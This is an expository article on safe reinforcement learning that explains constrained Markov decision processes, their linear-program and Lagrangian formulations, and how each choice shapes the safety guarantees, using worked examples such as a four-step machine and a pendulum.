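# How the computational formulation of safe reinforcement learning affects its safety guarantees

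## Constrained decision problems and what a safety guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of damage, danger or resource use below a threshold. The usual applications are robotics, driving and medical treatment. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the fine-tuning of language models, where developers want helpful answers and a limit on harmful ones. Researchers most often state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard treatment of CMDPs. Researchers can approach a CMDP with several computational methods, and a policy with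 a proof of safety under one method may have a weaker proof, or none, under another.

### The constrained Markov decision process

At each step of a Markov decision process, the environment is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a* and collects a reward *r(s,a)*, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. These transition probabilities make up the model. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its first state is drawn from an initial distribution.

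The constrained version adds one or more costs *cᵢ(s,a)*, each with a limit *dᵢ*. For episodes of *H* steps the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_i(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d_i, \qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

The symbol E stands for the average over all randomness in the first state, the policy's choices and the transitions. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit. When a process has no fixed end, authors sum over infinitely many steps and multiply the reward and cost at step *t* by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. This keeps the sums finite, but it also gives later harm less weight. With γ = 0.99, a unit of cost at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth as much as a unit at step 0.

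*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes a classical result of Altman's. When there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. That policy may have to randomise, because a deterministic policy can exceed the limit or stay well below it, while randomising between actions can meet it exactly.

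### A machine that runs for four steps

For example, suppose a machine runs for four steps. At each step it goes either fast, with reward 1 and cost 1, or slow, with reward 0.2 and cost 0. The expected total cost may not exceed 1.

In CMDP terms, *H* is 4, the state only needs to record the current step, and the environment is deterministic. The cost of an episode is its number of fast steps, so the limit allows one fast step per episode on average. Always going fast earns a reward of 4 but has a cost of 4, which exceeds the limit, while always going slow earns 0.8 with zero cost.

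The machine can go fast with any probability at any step, so there is a continuum of policies between these two. It can also choose at random before the first step, going fast for all four steps with probability 1/4 and slow for all four otherwise. This is a mixture policy, which picks one of several stored policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. The expected cost in this example is 1/4 × 4 = 1, just within the limit.

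### Linear programs, convex programs and iterative methods

A linear program is the problem of finding numbers that maximise a weighted sum while other weighted sums satisfy given equalities and inequalities. For example, the problem might be to maximise 3*x* + 2*y* where *x* and *y* are not negative, *x* is at most 3 and *x* + *y* is at most 4. The permitted points form a flat-sided region, and the maximum, 11, is at the corner where *x* is 3 and *y* is 1. A problem with thousands of unknowns has the same structure in more dimensions. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region, while interior-point methods move through its inside and have a running time that grows only polynomially (no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size).

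A convex program minimises a bowl-shaped function, or maximises a dome-shaped one, over a region that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Any local optimum is also a global one, so a method can stop once it can find no improvement nearby. Boyd and Vandenberghe write in *Convex Optimization* that most optimisation problems cannot be solved, and that convex ones, including linear programs, are the exception. Whether a problem counts as convex can depend on how it is written. Their example is to minimise *x*₁² + *x*₂² subject to *x*₁/(1 + *x*₂²) ≤ 0 and (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 0, which does not meet their definition. Since 1 + *x*₂² is always positive, the first condition is equivalent to *x*₁ ≤ 0, and the second is equivalent to *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0. Rewriting the conditions this way makes the problem convex without changing which points are permitted. CMDPs can be rewritten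 in a similar way. Expected cost is in general not a convex function of a policy's action probabilities, but it is linear in the policy's occupancy measure, the frequency with which the policy visits each state and takes each action there.

An iterative method solves a problem, such as a linear or convex program, by starting from a guess and applying an update rule repeatedly until the error is small enough or time runs out. Simplex and interior-point methods are iterative, but they work on a complete description of the problem. The iterative methods of reinforcement learning improve a policy gradually and can often work from sampled episodes. Theorems about these methods bound the number of updates that suffice for an error of at most ε. For two related algorithms, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds that grow as 1/ε² and 1/ε³·⁵, ignoring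 logarithmic factors. Cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by about 3,200. The second bound is for the simpler algorithm, which takes a single policy step between adjustments of the Lagrange multipliers (the penalty weights on constraint violations), while the other algorithm solves a whole learning problem.

### What a guarantee covers

Two policies can both be proven safe yet behave very differently, because the proofs bound different things. The CMDP formula bounds an average. *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on rare high-cost outcomes, objects that a policy can meet such a limit by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs. The all-or-nothing machine meets the limit this way. The table applies four common requirements to it, where *C* is the total cost of an episode.

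| Requirement | Condition | All-or-nothing machine | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average of *C* ≤ 1 | 1 | yes |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), worst tenth | average of *C* over the worst 10% of episodes ≤ 1 | 4 | no |
| Chance constraint | probability that *C* > 1 is at most 0.1 | 0.25 | no |
| Almost-sure constraint | probability that *C* ≤ 1 equals 1 | 0.75 | no |

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses CVaR in place of the expected cost. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, pairs the other three measures with "anytime" versions, in which the condition must hold for the running total at every step. This makes no difference to an almost-sure limit if costs are never negative, because the running total is then highest at the end. It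 does matter for a car that can refuel, because buying petrol later doesn't help if the tank is empty now. One system may need several kinds of limit together. McMahan's lay summary describes a vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel, an expected limit on carbon dioxide and a chance limit on wear.

A limit on expected cost can sometimes enforce a limit on probability. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state. The probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so holding that number to 0.01 keeps the probability to 1% or less. Wachi and colleagues class this as a conservative approximation, because it also rules out policies that meet the probability limit. For example, a policy that enters the unsafe region in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps meets the 1% requirement, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times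 the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that, with a suitable cost function, the expected-cost constraint can imply the probabilistic one, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

The expected cost in a CMDP also depends on where episodes begin. A policy whose expected cost is 0 from one state and 2 from another meets a limit of 1 if the two starting states are equally likely. If deployment always begins in the second state, the expected cost is twice the limit. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a constrained decision process, unlike an ordinary one, generally has no policy that is optimal from every starting state, so a change in the initial distribution can require solving the problem again.

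Even with the right starting point, the formula does not limit the expected cost still to come partway through an episode. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) adds the requirement that, after every possible history, the expected future cost must stay within a limit attached to the current state. In the paper's example, a process starts in state *s*₁ or *s*₂ with equal probability and moves to *s*₃, where one action brings reward 1 and cost 1 and the other brings neither. The limit on future cost is 0 at *s*₁ and 1 at the other two states. A stationary policy's choice at *s*₃ cannot depend on the starting state, so to meet the limit at *s*₁ it must always take the action with no reward, and it earns nothing. A policy with memory can take the rewarding action only after *s*₂, which earns an expected γ/2.

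Primal-dual methods alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers. Lu and colleagues note that theorems for these methods typically cover a mixture of all the policies produced during training. People usually deploy the last policy, which the theorems may not cover. The theorems also allow a violation of up to ε, so even the mixture may not strictly satisfy the constraints.

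An agent that is safe at the end of training may have acted unsafely during it. In a table of representative algorithms, Wachi and colleagues list eighteen that learn by interaction and limit expected cost. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have one that applies after convergence, and only DOPE has one that also applies during training. Learning from a fixed set of recorded data avoids the problem because the agent takes no actions in the world while it trains, though collecting the data may itself have involved unsafe actions.

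In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) aim for safety throughout training. The agent does not know how its environment responds to actions, so it draws a finite set of plausible responses from a statistical model and picks a policy that respects the limit under all of them. With enough draws, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth. The proof requires a rough initial model, a known bound on that model's error, and at least one policy that stays below the limit by some margin in every environment within that bound. Some such knowledge is necessary because nobody can certify a first action in a wholly unknown environment. The theorem can require many draws. Vignola and colleagues report safe policies with far fewer, but the theorem does not cover those runs. The guarantee also limits only the expected cost of each policy, so a single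 episode during training could exceed the limit without contradicting it.

### Exactness, scale and strictness

Researchers broadly agree on how to solve small problems. If the model is known and there are few states, linear programming finds an optimal randomised policy for the expected-cost problem in polynomial time. However, the program needs a variable for every state-action pair, and a state made up of thirty on-off readings has more than a billion possible values. Iterative methods that learn from samples can handle problems of that size, but their guarantees tend to be looser or to rest on further assumptions. Researchers disagree about how much of the exact guarantee to give up in order to solve larger problems, and about whether a guarantee on average cost is worth having.

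Stricter requirements can make the computation intractable. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) shows that maximising reward while keeping within a budget in every episode is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The proof uses the knapsack problem. Each step offers one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, and the agent packs it or leaves it. The four-step machine has this form and is easy to solve only because its steps are all alike. Finding the best policy is also NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic, even when the limit is on expected cost, as McMahan (2024) recounts in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*.

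These results concern exact answers in the worst case, and some of the difficulty goes away if the policy may exceed its limits slightly. McMahan (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a constant number of expected, chance and almost-sure limits if the policy may exceed each by a small ε. For the requirement that Gan and Mandal impose after every history, finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard. But they also give a polynomial-time algorithm for a near-optimal policy that can depend on its history and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen δ. The computational hardness in their problem therefore comes more from the ban on memory than from the stricter notion of safety.

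## The case for solving one linear or convex program

For a small CMDP with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best feasible policy, whereas a method that improves a policy step by step may stop at a local optimum. The solver also produces dual values that prove no feasible policy has a higher expected return. If no policy meets the constraints, it can produce a proof of that instead. Anyone can check either proof with basic arithmetic, without trusting the solver.

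### From action probabilities to visit frequencies

Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) point out in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is not convex in the policy's action probabilities. Suppose an agent enters a side road with probability *p* and, once there, takes a risky shortcut with probability *q*. The shortcut has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is *pq*. The policies (*p*, *q*) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) never take the shortcut, so their expected cost is 0, but the policy halfway between them, (1/2, 1/2), has an expected cost of 1/4. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints. If the limit on expected cost is 0.1, the first two policies are feasible but the halfway policy is not, so the feasible set is not convex either.

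The product disappears if the unknown is the frequency of the shortcut itself. Let μₜ(*s,a*) be the probability that the agent is in state *s* at step *t* and takes action *a* there. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these numbers. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, give the linear program for a fixed number of steps, and with cost limits added it reads

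$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu}\quad & \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\mu_t(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a}\mu_1(s,a)=\rho(s) && \text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_{a}\mu_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu_t(s,a) && \text{for every } s' \text{ and } t<H,\\
& \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,\mu_t(s,a)\le d_i && \text{for } i=1,\dots,m,\\
& \mu_t(s,a)\ge 0 && \text{for every } t, s, a.
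\end{aligned}
$$

Here ρ(*s*) is the probability that an episode starts in *s*, and *P*(*s′*|*s,a*) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s′* after action *a*. The agent must take some action in its first state, so the first line makes the action frequencies there add up to ρ(*s*). The second line is the flow constraint, which makes the probability of being in *s′* at the next step equal the total probability of moving there from the current step. Without it, a solver would put all the frequency on the most rewarding harmless action, whether or not the agent could reach the state where that action is available. The last two lines impose the cost limits and rule out negative frequencies.

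For endless discounted problems, Grontas and colleagues use one frequency per state-action pair and one flow constraint per state:

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

The equation describes a process that restarts with probability 1 − γ after each step and otherwise continues.

To get a policy from the solution, divide each frequency by the total for its state:

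$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu_t(s,a)}{\sum_{b}\mu_t(s,b)}.$$

If the total is zero, the policy never reaches the state at that step and can be assigned any action there. Every policy's frequencies satisfy the flow constraints, and any numbers that satisfy them are the frequencies of the policy that this division produces. A lemma in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that if a solution of the linear program has error ε but still satisfies the flow constraints, the resulting policy also has error ε.

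### The dual program and what it proves

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, whose solutions bound the original optimum. For the CMDP, the dual is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{V,\;\lambda\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s}\rho(s)\,V_1(s)+\sum_{i}\lambda_i d_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & V_t(s)\;\ge\; r(s,a)-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s') && \text{for every } t,s,a,
\end{aligned}
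$$

with *V* equal to zero after the last step. The multiplier λᵢ is a price per unit of cost *i*. *Vₜ*(*s*) is an upper bound on the reward, net of these charges, that any policy can collect from state *s* at step *t* onwards.

Take any μ that satisfies the first program and any *V* and λ that satisfy the second. Write *zₜ*(*s,a*) for the amount by which the left side of the dual inequality exceeds the right, and *Cᵢ* for the expected cost under μ. Then

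$$\text{dual value}-\text{reward of }\mu=\sum_{t,s,a}\mu_t(s,a)\,z_t(s,a)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(d_i-C_i).$$

Guo and Laurière prove this identity for problems without cost limits, where the second sum is absent. No term on the right can be negative, so the dual value is at least the reward of every feasible policy. If the dual value equals the reward of μ, then μ is optimal. This happens when the policy takes only actions with *z* = 0 and exactly meets every cost limit that has a positive Lagrange multiplier.

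The proof of infeasibility is a weighted sum of the limits that no policy can satisfy. Suppose the owner of the four-step machine also demands at least two fast steps per episode on average. As a cost limit, this requires minus the expected number of fast steps to be at most −2. Adding this to the original limit of 1, with weight 1 on each, gives 0 ≤ −1, so no policy can meet both. Grontas and colleagues can also compute a policy that violates conflicting limits as little as possible.

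### Solving the four-step machine

The machine's state only records the step, so the flow constraints merely require the frequencies of fast and slow to add up to 1 at each step. One unknown per step is enough. If *xₜ* is the probability of going fast at step *t*, the program is

$$\max_{0\le x_t\le 1}\;\sum_{t=1}^{4}(0.2+0.8\,x_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4\le 1.$$

The objective equals 0.8 plus 0.8 times the sum of the *xₜ*. That sum can be at most 1, so the optimum is 1.6. The dual subtracts a multiplier of 0.8 from the reward for each fast step. This leaves 0.2, the same as for a slow step, so four steps give 0.8 in total. Adding the multiplier times the limit, 0.8 × 1, gives an upper bound of 1.6, which proves that the solution is optimal. Other multipliers give valid but weaker bounds, such as 2.5 for a multiplier of 0.5 and 1.8 for a multiplier of 1. The optimal multiplier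 is also the rate at which the best reward increases with the limit, so raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 would add 0.08.

Any *xₜ* that sum to 1 earn the optimal 1.6, so the optimum does not determine when the machine goes fast. The simplex method stops at a corner of the permitted region, where the machine goes fast at exactly one step, say the first, and slow at the other three. Interior-point methods commonly use a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound near the edge of the region, and gradually weaken it. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) notes that the barrier keeps each solution strictly inside the region. Because the machine's four steps are interchangeable, such a method tends towards *xₜ* = 0.25 at every step, unless the software finishes by moving to a corner.

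Both answers are exact up to rounding. But the first machine goes fast once in every episode, while the second goes fast between zero and four times, and this difference matters when tail costs count. The all-or-nothing machine also goes fast with probability 1/4 at each step, so it and the second machine correspond to the same point in the linear program. An occupancy measure contains the frequency of each action at each step, but not which actions occur together in an episode.

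With one cost limit, a corner solution randomises in at most one state at one step, because it has at most one more positive frequency than the number of states it reaches, counting a state separately at each step. If the machine's limit were 1.5, a corner solution would go fast at one step, choose fast or slow with equal probability at another, and go slow at the remaining two.

### Convex objectives and constraints

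*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes ordinary and constrained decision problems as linear programs over the same region of frequencies. The objective can also be nonlinear in μ. If it is concave and the constraints are convex, the problem is a convex program.

This allows goals that depend on the whole pattern of visits. An exploring agent might maximise the entropy of μ, which is highest when it spreads its visits evenly. An imitator might have to keep μ close to an expert's frequencies. Fixed rewards per step cannot express some of these goals. On the machine, if fixed rewards make the even schedule (*xₜ* = 0.25) optimal among schedules with one expected fast step, they make all of those schedules equally good. Subtracting a small multiple of the sum of the *xₜ*² from the objective makes the even schedule the only optimum.

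The choice of distance affects which kind of solver is needed. Grontas and colleagues note that the problem is still a linear program if the imitator's limit applies to the sum of absolute differences from the expert's frequencies, or to the largest of them. With Euclidean distance, it becomes a second-order cone program, a more general kind of convex problem. They also show how to guard against a misestimated cost function by limiting how much worse the policy could do under any function in a convex set of candidates.

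Nonlinear objectives rule out dynamic programming, the usual method of working backwards through the values of states. The guarantee of a global optimum also holds only when the program optimizes over the frequencies directly. Milosevic and Scherf stress that the map from a neural network's parameters to the frequencies it produces is highly non-convex. They argue that deep reinforcement learning loses little by adopting nonlinear objectives, since its methods already search only locally. That is a good argument for more flexible objectives, but it also means that someone who trains a network does not get the convex program's guarantee.

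### Size and approximation

Even simple physical problems need many variables. Tercan and Ozay test their methods on a pendulum discretized into 50 angles, 50 velocities and 7 torques. This requires 17,500 variables for a discounted problem and 17,500 per step for a finite-horizon one. Adding a second joint, discretized the same way, would raise each number above 300 million.

Grontas and colleagues consider linear programs too slow even for fairly small problems. Their method keeps the convex formulation but alternates between two easier tasks. One is solving a decision problem with a quadratic penalty and no cost limits, and the other is moving the frequencies to the nearest point that meets the limits. The final iterate converges to a solution, and the method reached medium accuracy quickly on two benchmarks. It still stores a number for every state-action pair and needs the transition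 probabilities.

Approximate linear programming replaces the separate values *V*(*s*) with a weighted sum of a few chosen features of the state. The value program then has one unknown per feature instead of one per state, but it still has a constraint for every state-action pair, as Fathi and Lee (2026) point out in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*. The choice of features also limits how good the answer can be. In their version, which minimises cost, any feasible solution gives a lower bound on the true optimal cost at every state, but this bound is no longer guaranteed if the solver keeps only a sample of the constraints. *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes* (2017) adds that the sampled program may have no finite optimum. A known error bound for the sampled program assumes samples from an idealised distribution related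 to the optimal policy, which the solver is still trying to find.

Fathi and Lee generate better features by repeatedly applying a one-step lookahead to the current estimate. They prove convergence to the optimal values, but only if the solver can enforce every constraint, which it can't do on large problems.

These papers study problems without cost limits. For safety, weakening the flow constraints is more serious. *Dual-Based Weight Selection for Approximate Linear Programming* (Li, Cire and colleagues, 2026) writes the approximate program in terms of state-action frequencies and shows that it enforces the flow constraints only in weighted sums, one per feature. With a single constant feature, the program would constrain only the total frequency. A solver could then assign all of it to a high-reward action with no cost, in a state that the agent can almost never reach. These frequencies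 would meet any cost limit, but the policy obtained by normalising them might exceed it.

The approximate program's solution also depends on how much weight the objective gives each state, whereas any positive weights lead to the same values in the exact program. Li and colleagues want to weight states by how often the resulting policy visits them, but that policy depends on the weights. They therefore solve the program, compute how often its policy visits each state, update the weights and repeat. This procedure provably converges if they smooth the policy enough, and in their experiments it helped most when the features were rich.

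The program is also harder to solve from recorded data. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) restricts the frequencies and values to chosen families of functions and looks for a saddle point, where neither side of the program can improve alone. Even when the families contain the optimal solution, some saddle points correspond to policies that are not optimal. Extracting a policy from the estimated frequencies can also fail. In the paper's example, which has two states and two actions, exact extraction gives an optimal policy, but a common method of extracting it from a finite sample returns a worse policy with a probability that does not shrink as the sample grows. The paper's algorithm avoids extraction by making the policy a separate variable, but its guarantee requires the family chosen for the values to contain the value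 functions of all policies.

### Dependence on the starting distribution

A new starting distribution ρ can require a new policy, but ρ appears only in the dual's objective, so the old *V* and λ still satisfy the dual's constraints. Tercan and Ozay use this to bound the best reward under the new distribution without solving the program again. On 100 random problems with 100 states each, the median gap between the bound and the true optimum was below 0.3%, even for distributions far from the original.

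The bound limits how much reward a new policy could earn, but it doesn't show whether the old policy is still safe. In Tercan and Ozay's pendulum problem, water covers the lower half of the swing, and the policy has limits on time under water and on energy. They solved the problem for three starting distributions and tried each resulting policy on 100 random ones. They counted how often they could certify that the policy met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best reward.

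| Starting distribution used to find the policy | Certified cases out of 100 | Cases found by solving again |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly upright | 26 | 33 |
| Mostly hanging down | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform | 51 | 51 |

Computing the certificates took 0.03 seconds, while solving again took about 16 minutes. The policy for upright starts exceeded the energy limit under most other starting distributions. A pendulum that starts upright needs little torque, so the policy could use heavy torque elsewhere without adding much to the average. The other two policies met the limits under more distributions but sometimes used too little torque to come close to the best reward.

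The expected cost of a fixed policy is linear in the starting distribution ρ. A policy that meets its limits from each of several starting distributions therefore meets them from any mixture of those distributions, and a designer can check this without finding a new optimum. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) considers long-run averages in processes that settle into the same recurring set of states wherever they begin, so the starting state has no effect on the policy's average reward or costs.

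### Learning the model with confidence sets

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a learner can estimate them by counting and attach a margin of error to each estimate. The difficulty is that the flow constraints multiply transition probabilities by frequencies, and both are now unknown. The remedy is to add the next state to each frequency, so that μ(*s,a,s′*) measures how often the agent takes action *a* in *s* and lands in *s′*. With an estimate *P̂* and a margin ε, the condition becomes

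$$\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-\varepsilon\big)\,\mu(s,a)\;\le\;\mu(s,a,s')\;\le\;\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)+\varepsilon\big)\,\mu(s,a),$$

where μ(*s,a*) is the sum of μ(*s,a,s′*) over next states. These inequalities are linear, so the problem is still a linear program, and its solution determines both a policy and a plausible model.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses linear programming to learn in this setting. Over *T* episodes, the total shortfall in reward and the total excess cost both grow in proportion to √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. The average per episode therefore shrinks, but early policies can be unsafe. If the program optimises over the model as well as the policy, the result is a favourable model, and the policy may exceed its limits in the real environment.

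Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, therefore follow the optimistic search with a pessimistic check. They solve a second linear program to find the candidate policy's highest expected cost under any plausible model. If that cost exceeds the limit, they choose at random, before each episode, between the candidate and a baseline policy already known to be safe. Suppose the limit is 1, the baseline's expected cost is at most 0.5 and the candidate's could be as high as 2. Choosing the baseline with probability 2/3 gives an expected cost of at most 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. With high probability, every episode then meets the expected-cost limit, including during exploration. But this expectation averages over the random choice of policy. In about a third of episodes, the agent follows the candidate throughout, and its expected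 cost may be as high as 2.

A baseline close to the limit leaves little room for exploration. Let *g* be the baseline's known margin below the limit and *G* the largest margin that any policy could achieve. Zuo and Stradi first search safely for a baseline with a margin of at least *G*/2, then use it to learn. Up to constants, logarithmic factors and problem size, their bound on the shortfall against the best feasible policy is √*T*/*G* + 1/(*gG*). With *g* = 0.01 and *G* = 0.5, this is 2√*T* + 200, compared with about 100√*T* when learning from the original baseline. They also prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can improve the bound's dependence on *T*, *g* and *G* by more than logarithmic factors.

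Another option is to change the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) solves its estimated problem with a slightly looser limit when small violations are acceptable and a tighter one when they are not. However, it adds up cost minus limit over all episodes before checking whether the total is positive, so cautious episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. Zuo and Stradi's guarantee does not allow this.

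Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the approach to problems with several competing rewards. In each episode they solve a convex program to find the frequencies that are closest to a proposed update and meet an optimistic version of the limits, then mix the result with a safe baseline. With high probability, every policy they run meets its expected-cost limits. At the end they average the frequencies of all these policies and normalise the result into one policy. The averaged frequencies meet the limits because the limits are linear in the frequencies. Averaging action probabilities would not guarantee this. However, the theorem takes the average under the true transition probabilities, which a learner can only estimate. The method also needs a policy whose expected costs are strictly below every limit. If none is available, they learn one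 first, which can violate the limits, but the total violation stays bounded however long the learning continues.

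## The case for Lagrangian and primal-dual methods

The linear program needs the transition probabilities, or confidence sets around them, and a variable for every state-action pair. Lagrangian methods avoid both requirements by subtracting a penalty λ, the Lagrange multiplier, from the reward for each unit of cost. Maximising the total of *r* − λ*c*, where *r* and *c* are the reward and cost of each step, is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without constraints. Standard algorithms can then train a neural network policy on sampled episodes. The method must also find the right multiplier for each constraint, but the number of multipliers doesn't grow with the number of states. It raises a multiplier when the policy exceeds the corresponding cost limit and lowers it when the policy stays below.

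Lagrangian methods can also split a large problem into small ones. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) studies systems whose parts interact only through shared resources. For example, if a shop stocks ten products under one budget and each has 100 possible stock levels, the joint problem has 100¹⁰ states. Once the method puts a price on spending, the shop can plan each product separately, solving ten problems with 100 states each. On a queue-scheduling problem too large to solve exactly, this approach gave policies that matched or beat the best existing heuristics. However, it loosens the safety requirement. A pool of servers has a fixed capacity at every moment, but the constrained decision process limits only average use, so Chen and colleagues have to adjust the policy before applying it to the original problem.

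The reduction also works for the convex objectives that dynamic programming cannot handle. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) treats such a problem as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other can use any standard learning algorithm to learn a policy for them.

### The Lagrangian and the dual function

Write *R*(π) and *C*(π) for a policy's expected total reward and cost, and *d* for the limit. The Lagrangian is

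$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

With several constraints, each has its own price and its own term. The part λ*d* does not depend on the policy, so the policy that maximises *L* is the one that maximises the priced reward *r* − λ*c*. The dual function is the value of that maximum at each price:

$$D(\lambda)=\max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Like the value of the linear program's dual, *D*(λ) is an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy, for any multiplier λ. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best reward of a feasible policy.

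The dual function *D* is convex in λ even when the original problem is not convex in the policy. For a fixed policy, *L* is a straight line in λ with slope *d* − *C*(π), and *D* is the highest of these lines at each λ. For the policy that is best at the midpoint between two values of λ, *L* at the midpoint is the average of *L* at the two ends. Neither end value can exceed *D*, so *D* at the midpoint is at most the average of *D* at the ends. Every local minimum of *D* is therefore a global minimum. The slope of *D* is also easy to estimate, because it requires only the cost of a policy that is best at the current λ.

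For the four-step machine, a fast step is worth 1 − λ after the charge and a slow step is worth 0.2, so

$$D(\lambda)=4\cdot\max(1-\lambda,\;0.2)+\lambda.$$

When λ is below 0.8, the best policy always goes fast and *D* is 4 − 3λ. When λ is above 0.8, the best policy always goes slow and *D* is 0.8 + λ. The minimum of *D* is 1.6, at λ = 0.8. The linear program gives the same multiplier and reward because its dual is the same problem with the state values *V* as additional unknowns.

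### Why the duality gap is zero

In non-convex problems, the lowest upper bound given by the Lagrangian can lie well above anything a feasible solution achieves. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this does not happen in discounted constrained decision processes if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). With finitely many states and actions, the result follows from linear programming, but the theorem also covers continuous states and actions.

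The proof uses the function *f*(*x*), the best expected reward when the cost limit is *x*. For any two limits, the average of the best policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some third policy. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the third policy's reward and cost are the averages of the other two policies' values. It therefore meets the limit halfway between the original two, and *f* at that limit is at least the average of *f* at the original two. The same argument works for any other weighting, so *f* is concave.

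A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at the actual limit *d* and lies on or above it everywhere else. If this line has slope λ\*, a policy with cost *x* has reward at most *f*(*d*) + λ\*(*x* − *d*). Subtracting λ\*(*x* − *d*) from both sides shows that no policy's Lagrangian with multiplier λ\* exceeds *f*(*d*). So *D*(λ\*) equals *f*(*d*), the best constrained reward.

The strictly feasible policy ensures that the line is not vertical, so the multiplier λ\* is finite, and it also limits how large λ\* can be. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a policy stays below the limit by ξ, then λ\* is at most the difference between the best constrained reward and that policy's reward, divided by ξ. Always going slow earns 0.8 and stays 1 below the machine's limit, so λ\* is at most (1.6 −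 0.8)/1 = 0.8, which is its exact value here. A safe policy with a very small margin gives a much looser bound. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (Jain, Vaswani and colleagues, 2022) notes that solving an ordinary learning problem whose only goal is to keep the cost low gives the largest possible margin.

The averaging step in the proof needs policies that can randomise. If the machine's limit is 1.5 and its policy must be deterministic, it can take only one fast step and earns 1.6. The lowest bound is 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 2, so the gap is 0.4. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gap disappears for deterministic policies in continuous spaces if no single state ever has positive probability. Noise in the state can then replace randomness in the policy. For example,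 a robot can take one action when a sensor's last decimals are high and another when they are low. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves that the gap is zero and the Lagrange multiplier is bounded for an agent that cannot observe the full state.

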